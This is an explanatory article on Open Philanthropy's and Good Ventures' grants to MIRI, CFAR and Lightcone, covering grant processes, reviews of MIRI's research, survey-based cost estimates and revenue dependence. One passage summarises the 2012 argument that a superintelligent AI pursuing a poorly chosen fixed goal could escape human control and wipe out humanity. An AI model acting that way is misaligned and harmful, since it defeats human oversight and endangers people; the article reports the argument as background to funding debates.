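# Open Philanthropy's Funding of Rationalist Organizations and Good Ventures' 2024 Withdrawal

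## The funders, the organizations and the meaning of financial dependence

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organization that mainly helped a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away their technology fortune. From 2016 it recommended millions of dollars in grants to three San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on the dangers of advanced AI, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning at workshops, and Lightcone Infrastructure runs websites and a conference campus. All three belong to what its members call the rationalist community. The money came from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several kinds of work, which turned out to include building up the rationalist community.

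### Rationalists and effective altruists

The rationalists are a loose community of people who study how human reasoning goes wrong and try to reason better. They gathered around LessWrong, a discussion website that grew out of the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works at MIRI. Many of them came to believe early on that AI more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, and some moved to the Bay Area to work on the problem.

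Effective altruists, by contrast, ask how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. Their answers include malaria nets, farm animal welfare and preventing disasters that could kill everyone. A person can care about reasoning well without feeling a duty to give money away, and plenty of effective altruists have never read LessWrong. But many people belong to both groups, largely because both took up AI risk before most of the world had heard of it.

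CFAR's past finances illustrate the overlap. CFAR reports that between 2012 and 2020, a large majority of its donations came from people worried about AI, who gave mostly because its workshops found recruits for MIRI. A good part of its workshop revenue came from effective altruists, who were less reluctant to pay $3,900 for a ticket because they thought the workshop would help them do good better.

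### How a dollar reached a grantee

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. The couple set up Good Ventures in 2011, and by 2012 they had decided to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes, according to *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (Karnofsky, 2012). They never hired staff for Good Ventures and instead formed a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

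Good Ventures held the money, and Open Philanthropy's staff recommended grants. In 2023, the foundation paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and only about $4 million in other areas of interest to the foundation. The two bodies were legally separate but closely linked. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Tuna and Moskovitz covered Open Philanthropy's operating costs and held two of the four seats on the board of the company that employed its grantmakers. Tuna chaired that board.

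A grant usually began when a staff member, called the investigator, first spoke with a possible recipient and wrote a short memo for senior colleagues. If they agreed, the investigator spent some months on the case. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* gives one to three months as typical today, with about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator asks what the organization wants to do, what might go wrong, and how it would use grants of different sizes. The leadership then receives a longer memo and either approves the grant conditionally or turns it down. If they approve it, the recommendation goes to a legally separate funder such as Good Ventures, which makes its own checks and decides whether to pay.

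Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a three-year, $3.75 million grant to MIRI that Open Philanthropy recommended in October 2017 and Good Ventures awarded. The grant was for general support, which a recipient may spend on any of its work, and MIRI expected to use most of it for salaries.

The last step in this process, the foundation's approval, matters most for the events of 2024. Open Philanthropy's staff could spend months on an organization and want to fund it, but they could not commit Good Ventures' money, and the foundation could still decline. In its June 2024 announcement, Good Ventures said explicitly that the foundation, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had chosen to withdraw from these kinds of work.

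This power rarely shows up as rejected grants. Coefficient Giving reports that more than 99.5% of the grants its leadership conditionally approved went on to receive funding, and that most of the exceptions were grants the recipient asked to cancel or postpone. That figure covers only proposals that reached the end of an investigation. When a foundation rules out a whole kind of work in advance, the staff have no reason to finish a proposal for it, so the foundation rarely has to refuse one.

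Eli Rose, who worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, later wrote a comment that Lightcone reprinted in its 2025 fundraising appeal. Rose thought LessWrong and its sister site for AI researchers had been strongly positive for AI safety. Rose also wrote that Good Ventures' exit came before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding, or at what level, and was unsure what the decision would have been. By this account, Good Ventures did not reject a completed recommendation to fund Lightcone.

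Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", a description that no longer fitted. Money from other donors passed $100 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and $200 million in 2025, as Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. These donors can in principle fund a grant that Good Ventures will not, but they were little help to a rationalist website in 2024 because, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, most of their money went to global health. The couple kept their seats on the board, which Tuna still chairs.

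### The three recipients

MIRI, founded in 2000, is the oldest of the three. Until about 2022 it mainly did technical research on how to build AI more capable than people without causing a catastrophe. It has since turned to warning the public and governments that efforts to build such AI should stop. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Around the same time, another MIRI team drafted an international agreement to halt the race to build such AI. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, within its range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2024.

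CFAR is younger and now much smaller. Its executive director, Anna Salamon, co-founded it in 2011, according to Manifund's *CFAR 2025/6 Fundraiser*, though 2012 is the more common founding date. Its main product is a four-and-a-half-day retreat where about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers practice reasoning techniques on problems from their own lives. Roughly 1,900 people have attended a program of at least that length. CFAR was active from 2012 to 2020 and then "went pretty quiet until mid-2025" (CFAR, 2025). It held new workshops in November 2025 and January 2026 and announced another for the following autumn. Its instructors, most of whom once worked full-time, are now very part-time and paid by the hour. Two gifts in 2025, of $150,000 and $166,000, suggest its current scale.

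For years CFAR was also the legal parent of the team that became Lightcone. Under this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, an established charity takes in donations for a project that is not itself a charity. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, eventually set up a separate nonprofit and described the move on Manifund's crowdfunding page *Lightcone Infrastructure*. Grants recorded as going to CFAR may therefore have paid for LessWrong.

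Lightcone has no clear founding date for the same reason. Its team rebuilt LessWrong, launched the new version in 2017 and started the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2022 Lightcone bought Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley, which it rents out for conferences and residencies. The core staff was only about six people in late 2024, but the campus makes the budget large. In 2025 Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million from clients. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects cost about $1.7 million more and earned very little.

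### Three measures of dependence

An organization depends on a funder to the extent that the funder's departure would force it to change what it does. The percentage of its funding that comes from that funder is an incomplete measure of dependence, because it leaves out how long the organization could operate without the money and whether anyone else would replace it.

**Revenue share** is the part of an organization's income in a given year that comes from one funder. It can mislead in at least two ways, one of which is timing. If MIRI had counted its whole 2017 grant in the year of the award, Open Philanthropy's share would have jumped that year and dropped sharply in the next two, while MIRI was still using the money to pay salaries. Spread evenly over the three years, the grant came to $1.25 million a year.

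It is also difficult to decide what to count as income. In 2025 Lightcone received roughly $3.1 million in donations and $3.2 million from Lighthaven's clients. A donor who gave $1 million would have supplied about 16% of its total income but 32% of its donations. The higher figure better reflects who keeps LessWrong going, because Lighthaven did not earn enough to cover its own costs.

Some organizations limit in advance the share of their revenue that can come from one source. GiveWell, for example, reports that operating support from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving is capped at 20% of its operating expenses.

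**Runway** is how long an organization can operate on the money it already has. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve and had a middle estimate of $8 million for the next year's budget, so it could have run for about 15 months without raising more money. Its goal is two years. Around the same time, Lightcone had less than one month of runway. Both figures date from well after Good Ventures' announcement, so they are weak evidence of how exposed either organization was in 2024, but they show how much runway can differ between neighboring organizations. Runway is harder to calculate when an organization owns a building. CFAR owns a venue in Bodega Bay and estimates that selling it would cover a few years of its present, fairly minimal budget. But a building can't cover next week's payroll, and selling it may end the work done there.

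The remaining measure is **how easily the money could be replaced**. This depends on how many other funders would pay for the same work, how much they could give and how long they would take to decide. It is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody can observe it properly until the funder has gone. A list of past donors offers a clue. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names or describes twelve contributors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000. They include Open Philanthropy, several cryptocurrency investors, the Thiel Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. But past donors may not give again. When MIRI raised money in 2025, it said it did not know how many of its past funders would also support its new public campaign.

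A nonprofit's ability to replace lost funding can matter more than the share of its income that came from its main funder. Suppose two nonprofits, Alder and Birch, each take in $1 million a year, spend all of it, and have $300,000 in savings. Each then loses its main funder overnight and at first tries to keep its spending unchanged.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income per year | $600,000 (60%) | $400,000 (40%) |
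| Savings | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| New money from other funders | $500,000 a year, starting after six months | None |
| Time until savings run out | Six months | Nine months |
| Lasting cut to the budget | 10% | 40% |

Alder's savings run out after six months, just as several other funders begin giving it a combined $500,000 a year. This leaves it $100,000 a year short, so it has to trim its budget. Birch lost less and its savings last nine months, but nobody else pays for the kind of work it does, so it must then shrink by two-fifths. If *s* is the lost funder's share of income and *r* is the fraction of that money which others eventually replace, the lasting loss is *s* × (1 − *r*). This is 0.6 × (1 − 5/6), or 10% of the budget, for Alder and 0.4 × (1 − 0), or 40%, for Birch.

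The difference would affect the two directors long before any funder left. Birch's director has more to fear from a quarrel with a funder who supplies 40% than Alder's director has from one who supplies 60%, and so has a stronger reason to drop a project the funder dislikes. The funder doesn't have to threaten anyone, as long as the director knows that no one else would replace the money.

Savings can change the comparison. If neither organization had any, Birch would have to cut its spending by 40% at once but might survive as a smaller group. Alder would go six months without 60% of its income and could close before the new funders finished their paperwork.

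## How Open Philanthropy judged the organizations and set the size of its grants

Open Philanthropy published far more of its reasoning about MIRI than about CFAR or Lightcone. Its doubts about MIRI began before Open Philanthropy existed, with a long critique that Holden Karnofsky posted on LessWrong in May 2012, when he was co-executive director of GiveWell.

### Karnofsky's critique and MIRI's reply

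People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate MIRI, which was then called the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend it to donors.

Karnofsky began with the institute's argument as he understood it, which was that someone might build an AI vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. The AI would probably pursue a fixed goal, or "utility function", and people would not be able to stop it. Unless its builders chose that goal with great care, it would in effect wipe out humanity. The institute concluded that somebody should work out in advance how to write a safe, or "Friendly", goal.

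Karnofsky thought this plan was dangerous even if it went well. He put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if the institute switched on its AI, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that it was safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and nobody could test this one.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, finds possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would work out the best action and also carry it out. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected that a very advanced AI could too. He complained that the institute had published practically nothing on why such an AI would have to be an agent. He thought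 its work might make a catastrophe more likely if it steered people toward building agents.

The rest of Karnofsky's critique concerned the organization itself. He saw in it several traits of ineffective charities, and he saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to the task. He concluded that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than donating. But he called reducing such risks a fairly promising cause, and said he would probably try to raise money for the institute if someone changed his mind.

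Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft. He thought many of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and that the rest, including the point about tools, were wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was already changing comprehensively and that he still thought it deserved donations. LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky* lists a longer reply by Muehlhauser and another by Yudkowsky on tool AI.

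The two sides kept talking, and in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asked Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky who at MIRI was doing what. Open Philanthropy later wrote that its informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually make it a focus area. MIRI had therefore influenced Open Philanthropy's priorities before receiving any money from it.

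### The 2016 review of MIRI's research

By 2016 MIRI had spent about three years on Agent Foundations, a highly theoretical research program that belonged to no established academic field. Few people were clearly qualified to judge it, so Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and had several people examine each one.

MIRI sent five papers. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. An example is how confident a computer should be that a distant digit of pi is a 7 before it has calculated that digit. The other paper dealt with how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

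Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned toward newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. This also helped with a conflict of interest, since Paul Christiano, one of its four technical advisers, had collaborated with MIRI and might have contributed to some of its older work. The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

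| Result | Who reviewed it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Two advisers, one outside reviewer | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | Two advisers, two outside reviewers | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Two advisers, two outside reviewers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Two advisers, two outside reviewers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
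| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer | Not public |

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research program and its relevance to safer AI. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions. According to one summary of that discussion, the five results together matched what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

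MIRI had predicted that, even if it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed unless they had far more time to talk with its researchers. If MIRI was right, the low ratings are weak evidence against its work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress.

The advisers also doubted that the research was relevant, and better papers would not have removed that doubt. They generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. MIRI had announced a second program, on machine learning, in May 2016, but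 there was too little work on it to review.

Open Philanthropy called its view of the program's relevance "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the adviser most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the other advisers. His past work with MIRI could also explain his optimism.

### Why MIRI received $500,000 anyway

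Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of the review. It still recommended $500,000, which Good Ventures awarded in August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016). MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

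Several of the reasons had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI's goals match human values, as early as 2001. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for this. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought it should compensate them, though not with the full $500,000.

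Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI because it expected the organization to bring more technical people into AI safety, mostly without drawing them away from places where they would do more good. It valued having some researchers who were pessimistic about standard approaches and looked for ways those approaches could fail. It also thought it might have misjudged MIRI's research. If so, a grant could be very valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to support such unusual work.

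However, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it. MIRI also had little contact with universities, and only one of its researchers, a recent hire, had much practical experience with machine learning.

Open Philanthropy chose the figure of $500,000 without calculating it. It thought it could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on the one it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It expected to recommend similar amounts to strong, though not the very strongest, academic groups. MIRI did not need the money to survive, since it spent about $2 million a year and had at least $2.4 million in reserve.

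Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, partly because recurring support would help MIRI plan. But to continue its support after two years, it would probably want impressive results in machine learning, a stronger case that the research was relevant, or some other new benefit.

### The larger grant of October 2017

The increase came sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the new three-year, $3.75 million grant largely to one review of MIRI's work on logical induction, which MIRI had presented in person the year before. The anonymous reviewer worked in machine learning, cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

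One favorable review did not persuade the other advisers, and Open Philanthropy remained skeptical given the balance of their opinions. But it became more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This fits what Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures in exchange for a few very large successes. A grant with a 5% chance of returning 100 times its cost has a higher expected return than one certain to return three times its cost. A funder who reasons this way can greatly increase a grant while still thinking that the work will probably fail.

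By late 2017, Open Philanthropy also worried less about what a large grant to MIRI would signal, because it had made several more grants in AI safety. In 2016 it had made few, so a large one to MIRI might have looked like a strong endorsement.

The new grant was $1.25 million a year, a little less than the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had declined to give 14 months earlier. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Neither of its published reasons involved the machine learning program, though in 2016 it had hoped that program might prove more valuable than Agent Foundations.

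### How the committee set the sums for 2019 and 2020

A small committee voted on the size of the next two grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes its members as staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organizations. They read material the organizations had submitted, discussed it, and then voted separately on how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees. Members could also vote to save part of the budget for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set each grant.

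Averaging gives a single enthusiast considerable influence. If three members would give an organization $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, the grant is $3 million, although two of them wanted less. Under majority rule, the enthusiast could not push the grant above $2 million. Open Philanthropy wanted this effect, since it chose averages over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgment.

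Open Philanthropy said it needed a committee because it found it hard to decide the right size for these grants as the organizations grew, and because it did not think it was overseeing the organizations as closely as it should, given how much of their funding it provided. It also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them.

Open Philanthropy did not name the committee's members or disclose any conflicts of interest in this account, although in 2016 it had named its four technical advisers and mentioned Christiano's earlier work with MIRI. Outsiders who know a small group of organizations well may have friends or former colleagues there. Without the names, readers cannot check whether such ties affected the votes, or whether one member's high figure pulled up the average.

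In February 2019 the committee's votes produced a two-year grant on top of the one from 2017. Open Philanthropy added money that November, bringing the total to $2,652,500, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). MIRI planned to spend it on research, a summer fellowship, workshops for computer scientists and internships. A much larger grant followed in April 2020. For both grants, Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the amount.

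| Award | Amount | Who decided | Main published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Named staff, after outside reviews | Past contributions, and the chance that the review was wrong |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | Named staff | A very positive review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Committee | Average of the votes |
| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | Committee | Average of the votes |

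The four grants add up to $14,606,250, and the committee set about 71% of that. A separate $150,000 paid for a program to retrain people for AI safety work. Open Philanthropy explained its smallest general grant to MIRI at great length, but explained its largest in only a few sentences, in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)* (2020). Timing may explain part of the increase in 2020, because the 2017 grant was due to run out that autumn. The public explanation does not include the committee's view of what MIRI had achieved since 2017.

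The committee also set the size of grants to other organizations, including one of $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two in-house teams.

### CFAR: a pipeline of people

Open Philanthropy valued CFAR's workshops mainly for what participants went on to do. *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* attributes a two-year, $1,035,000 grant in 2016 to CFAR's success in attracting talented people to causes such as AI risk. The workshops seemed to have played a significant part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, which also works on such risks. MIRI had found several new researchers through a summer program that CFAR ran for it.

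When Open Philanthropy decided on the CFAR grant, it guessed that CFAR's recruiting for MIRI might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons for the grant, it had finished reviewing MIRI, and its estimate of that value was substantially lower.

Open Philanthropy's main reservation was CFAR's management, which it considered below its normal standard, and it made the grant partly to fix this. Most of the money was for improvements such as higher salaries, an operations employee and outside accountants. The grant also included $120,000 for a European summer program for mathematically gifted teenagers, modeled on SPARC, a similar program in San Francisco that CFAR helped to run and Open Philanthropy funded separately. To win a renewal, CFAR had to publish measures of its impact, improve its financial reports and raise money more effectively.

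Open Philanthropy found that CFAR had largely met these milestones, and in January 2018 it renewed its support with $1 million over two years. This time it would judge CFAR mainly on evidence that its programs led people into better careers.

The next grant was the last for general support. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)* (2020) records $375,000 in February 2020 as an "exit grant" to cover about one year. It repeats the earlier reasons for valuing the workshops but does not explain why general support was ending. CFAR may have failed to produce the evidence about careers that Open Philanthropy had asked for, but Open Philanthropy did not say so. Its list of grants to CFAR also includes a later one of $700,000 for SPARC in 2022.

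### LessWrong and Lightcone: larger grants, shorter explanations

There is even less published reasoning for the grants to LessWrong. Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support* (2020) records a grant of $300,000 in April 2020 for a website that "seeks to improve reasoning and decision-making" and for its team's other projects. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking to the effective altruism community, investigated the grant. A later grant of $460,000 had the same description.

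In September 2022 the team, by then called Lightcone, received far more, a total of $4.5 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support*. The money was for work that included LessWrong and shared offices, and its stated purpose was to support the community of people trying to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. The grants of October 2023 were about a third smaller, at $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $370,000 was an exit grant for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, according to Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* (2023). That record also gives no reason for the reduction.

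### The 2020 survey

The best public evidence of how Open Philanthropy's staff compared LessWrong and CFAR with other organizations comes from a survey that Zabel and Eli Rose ran between September and November 2020. They wanted to know what had led promising people into "longtermist priority work", meaning work that Open Philanthropy considered important for humanity's long-run future, such as preventing disasters from AI or engineered diseases. Open Philanthropy had decided to stop general support for CFAR seven months before the survey began, so the survey could not have caused that decision.

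Zabel and Rose asked advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good. Open Philanthropy reported that they invited 242 of these people to fill out a questionnaire and 217 responded. Respondents received $200, and most took around three hours to complete it.

One part of the survey listed 34 organizations, writings and meeting places. Respondents rated each on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". Open Philanthropy turned each answer into a number, such as −1 for "slightly hindered" and 3 for "helped".

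Open Philanthropy also weighted each respondent's answers by how much good it expected from that person's career. Someone with a weight of 20 counted as much as two people with a weight of 10 each. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support helped assign these weights, so some of the people who had set the size of MIRI's grants also helped decide whose answers counted most.

An organization's score is the sum, over all respondents, of each person's weight times the number for their answer. Suppose one person with a weight of 40 answers "helped" and another with a weight of 10 answers "slightly hindered". The organization scores (40 × 3) − (10 × 1) = 110 impact points. If it had spent $11,000, each point would have cost $100.

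Lightcone Infrastructure printed these results in its fundraising appeal in late 2024:

| Organization | Approximate cost per weighted impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity | $88 |
| CEA, with its online forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

Open Philanthropy's own posts about the survey explain the points and give the top ten for each measure. It kept the full rankings in a private version because it feared that readers would judge low scorers too harshly. The dollar figures therefore reached the public through Lightcone, which had an obvious interest in publishing a table that made LessWrong look good. But Rose, who had helped to design the survey, did not dispute the numbers. He commented under the appeal that the method behind the estimates broadly made sense, while stressing how rough such calculations are.

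The table is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy had chosen organizations partly by how easily it could get their budgets, and Lightcone removed one at that organization's request, noting that it had ranked below LessWrong. LessWrong therefore ranked second among five organizations, not among everything in the survey.

LessWrong did well in the table partly because of its low cost. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose put both LessWrong and CFAR in a "second tier" for total impact, behind 80,000 Hours, CEA and Yudkowsky's writings, among others. SPARC benefits even more from low costs, since volunteers do most of the work and the estimate leaves out the value of their time.

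The choice of respondents may have favored some organizations. Some advisers who recommended respondents worked at organizations in the survey, and leaders of several of those organizations, including MIRI and CFAR, commented on its design. The survey also missed people who had left the field entirely because of a bad experience. This could matter more for LessWrong and CFAR than for the others. Respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for rationalist organizations and writings, so these may also have driven more people away.

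Even accurate figures would describe past spending, while a funder needs to know what additional money would achieve. Rose suspected that extra money helps LessWrong less than it helps many other grantees, since users write most of what appears on the site. He guessed that its returns diminish perhaps three to ten times more steeply, an estimate he called "very made-up". As a crude adjustment for additional funding, multiplying LessWrong's $46 by three to ten gives $138 to $460, a range that includes the figures for CEA and CFAR.

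### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with about 350 respondents. Lightcone published only counts from it, rounded to the nearest five, of how often respondents listed something among their four most important influences. 80,000 Hours had 125 mentions, university groups 90 and effective altruism conferences 70. LessWrong, excluding Yudkowsky's writing, had 40, and Lightcone's other work had 15.

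Lightcone then divided the counts by its own estimates of what each organization had spent, which gave 6.8 mentions per million dollars for itself and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. It admitted that this was "an abuse of numbers". The lead is too small to mean much, because Lightcone's 55 mentions combine two rounded counts. The true total could be as low as 51, or about 6.3 per million dollars, which would put Lightcone just behind 80,000 Hours.

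The two surveys were one of several kinds of evidence that Open Philanthropy used. Lightcone's funding rose in 2022, which is consistent with the favorable 2020 results, but Open Philanthropy never published how much those results contributed to the increase.

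## How much of their income came from Open Philanthropy, and why it was hard to replace

When Good Ventures announced its withdrawal in June 2024, only Lightcone still relied heavily on grants recommended by Open Philanthropy. MIRI had received about two-thirds of its 2020 income from those grants, but the last of them ran out around the spring of 2022, and by then MIRI had received two very large cryptocurrency gifts. CFAR never got more than about a third of its yearly income from Open Philanthropy's general support, which ended with an exit grant in 2020.

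### Counting the grants year by year

American charities report their income each year on a tax return called Form 990. The revenue figures for MIRI below come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organization ProPublica's database of these returns. The database also includes CFAR's returns. Lightcone was legally part of CFAR in these years, so it filed no return of its own and its income appears in CFAR's figures.

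The table splits each grant into equal yearly parts, starting with the year of the award. MIRI's 2020 figure is half of its 2019 grant ($1,326,250) plus half of its 2020 grant ($3,851,875), or $5,178,125. MIRI's revenue that year was $7,839,756, so Open Philanthropy's share was 66%. The table includes only general support, not grants for particular programs such as SPARC.

| Year | Grants to MIRI | MIRI's revenue | Share | Grants to CFAR (from 2021, to Lightcone) | CFAR's revenue, including Lightcone's | Share |
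|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50m | $2.36m | 21% | $0.52m | $1.98m | 26% |
| 2017 | $1.25m | $5.94m | 21% | $0.52m | $2.11m | 25% |
| 2018 | $1.25m | $5.71m | 22% | $0.50m | $3.86m | 13% |
| 2019 | $2.58m | $4.76m | 54% | $0.50m | $1.57m | 32% |
| 2020 | $5.18m | $7.84m | 66% | $0.38m | $2.32m | 16% |
| 2021 | $3.85m | $25.56m | 15% | at most $0.46m | $4.53m | at most 10% |
| 2022 | none | $1.91m | 0% | $2.25m | $11.65m | 19% |
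| 2023 | none | $1.86m | 0% | $3.73m | $9.09m | 41% |

Spreading the grants across years differently would change some of these percentages, but MIRI's own account fits the method used here fairly well. When MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant, the only other Open Philanthropy money it expected that year was about $1.06 million, the second half of the 2019 grant, so it had apparently already received the last installment of the 2017 grant. MIRI also can't have counted the whole 2020 grant as income in 2020, because its contributions from all donors that year were slightly less than the grant alone.

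MIRI instead measured its dependence by comparing the grants with its planned spending. It added the $1.06 million to the new $7.7 million and divided by two to get $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The forecast was accurate, since MIRI spent an average of $7.26 million a year over that period, and $4.38 million is 60% of that.

### MIRI before and after the cryptocurrency gifts

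MIRI had other substantial donors from the start. Around the time of Open Philanthropy's first $500,000, MIRI received $300,000 from one donor, Blake Borgeson. Open Philanthropy provided less than a quarter of MIRI's income in 2017 and 2018.

Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's income then jumped from 22% to 54% in 2019. Its yearly support roughly doubled, but MIRI's income from everyone else fell by half, from about $4.5 million to $2.2 million. If the other income had held steady, the share would have risen only to about 37%.

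The institutional donors that might have filled a gap were much smaller. In 2020 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on such risks, gave MIRI $300,000, half of what MIRI had predicted. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations for reducing catastrophic risks, gave $100,000. The two grants together equaled about 5% of Open Philanthropy's new grant.

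Good Ventures supplied only part of that grant, which it records as $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to support some of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership and other funders covered Delo's part. Counting only Good Ventures' money lowers the 2020 share from 66% to about 57%.

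In 2021, an anonymous investor gave MIRI cryptocurrency that it sold for about $15.6 million. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million more. Together, the two gifts were worth more than all the general support Open Philanthropy ever recommended for MIRI. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift a year through 2024, with the rest available in 2025.

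The gifts explain why Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's revenue fell to 15% in 2021. Without them, the share would have been about 69%. The two donors had given MIRI enough to do without Open Philanthropy for several years. Open Philanthropy's money still equaled 57% of what MIRI spent in 2021, so MIRI had not found a cheaper way to operate or a broad new base of donors.

MIRI then paid for its work largely from these savings. It spent $5.3 million in 2022 and $6.9 million in 2023, while taking in about $1.9 million each year. At the end of 2023 it had net assets of $19.7 million, enough for nearly three years of spending at that year's rate. The low income suggests that MIRI had not replaced Open Philanthropy with another source of regular income. It is only weak evidence that donors had lost interest, because an organization with that much money has little reason to ask for more.

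### CFAR's donors and workshop fees

CFAR could charge for its work, which MIRI mostly could not. From 2016 to 2020 it earned about $1.35 million from its programs, or 11% of its revenue. Open Philanthropy's general support made up about 20%, and most of the rest came from other donors.

These percentages probably understate CFAR's dependence a little. Its returns may include donations meant for LessWrong, which would make CFAR's own income look larger than it was. The percentages also leave out Open Philanthropy's support for SPARC. If the $300,000 grant to LessWrong in 2020 went through CFAR, Open Philanthropy's share of the combined income that year was 29% instead of 16%.

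Workshop fees were never enough to run CFAR. In its best year, 2020, it earned $484,000 from programs, which covered only a quarter of its spending. In 2021, after CFAR had largely stopped holding workshops, program income fell to $26,000. This drop of $458,000 was larger than the $375,000 exit grant, so CFAR lost more income by not teaching than it lost when Open Philanthropy's general support ended.

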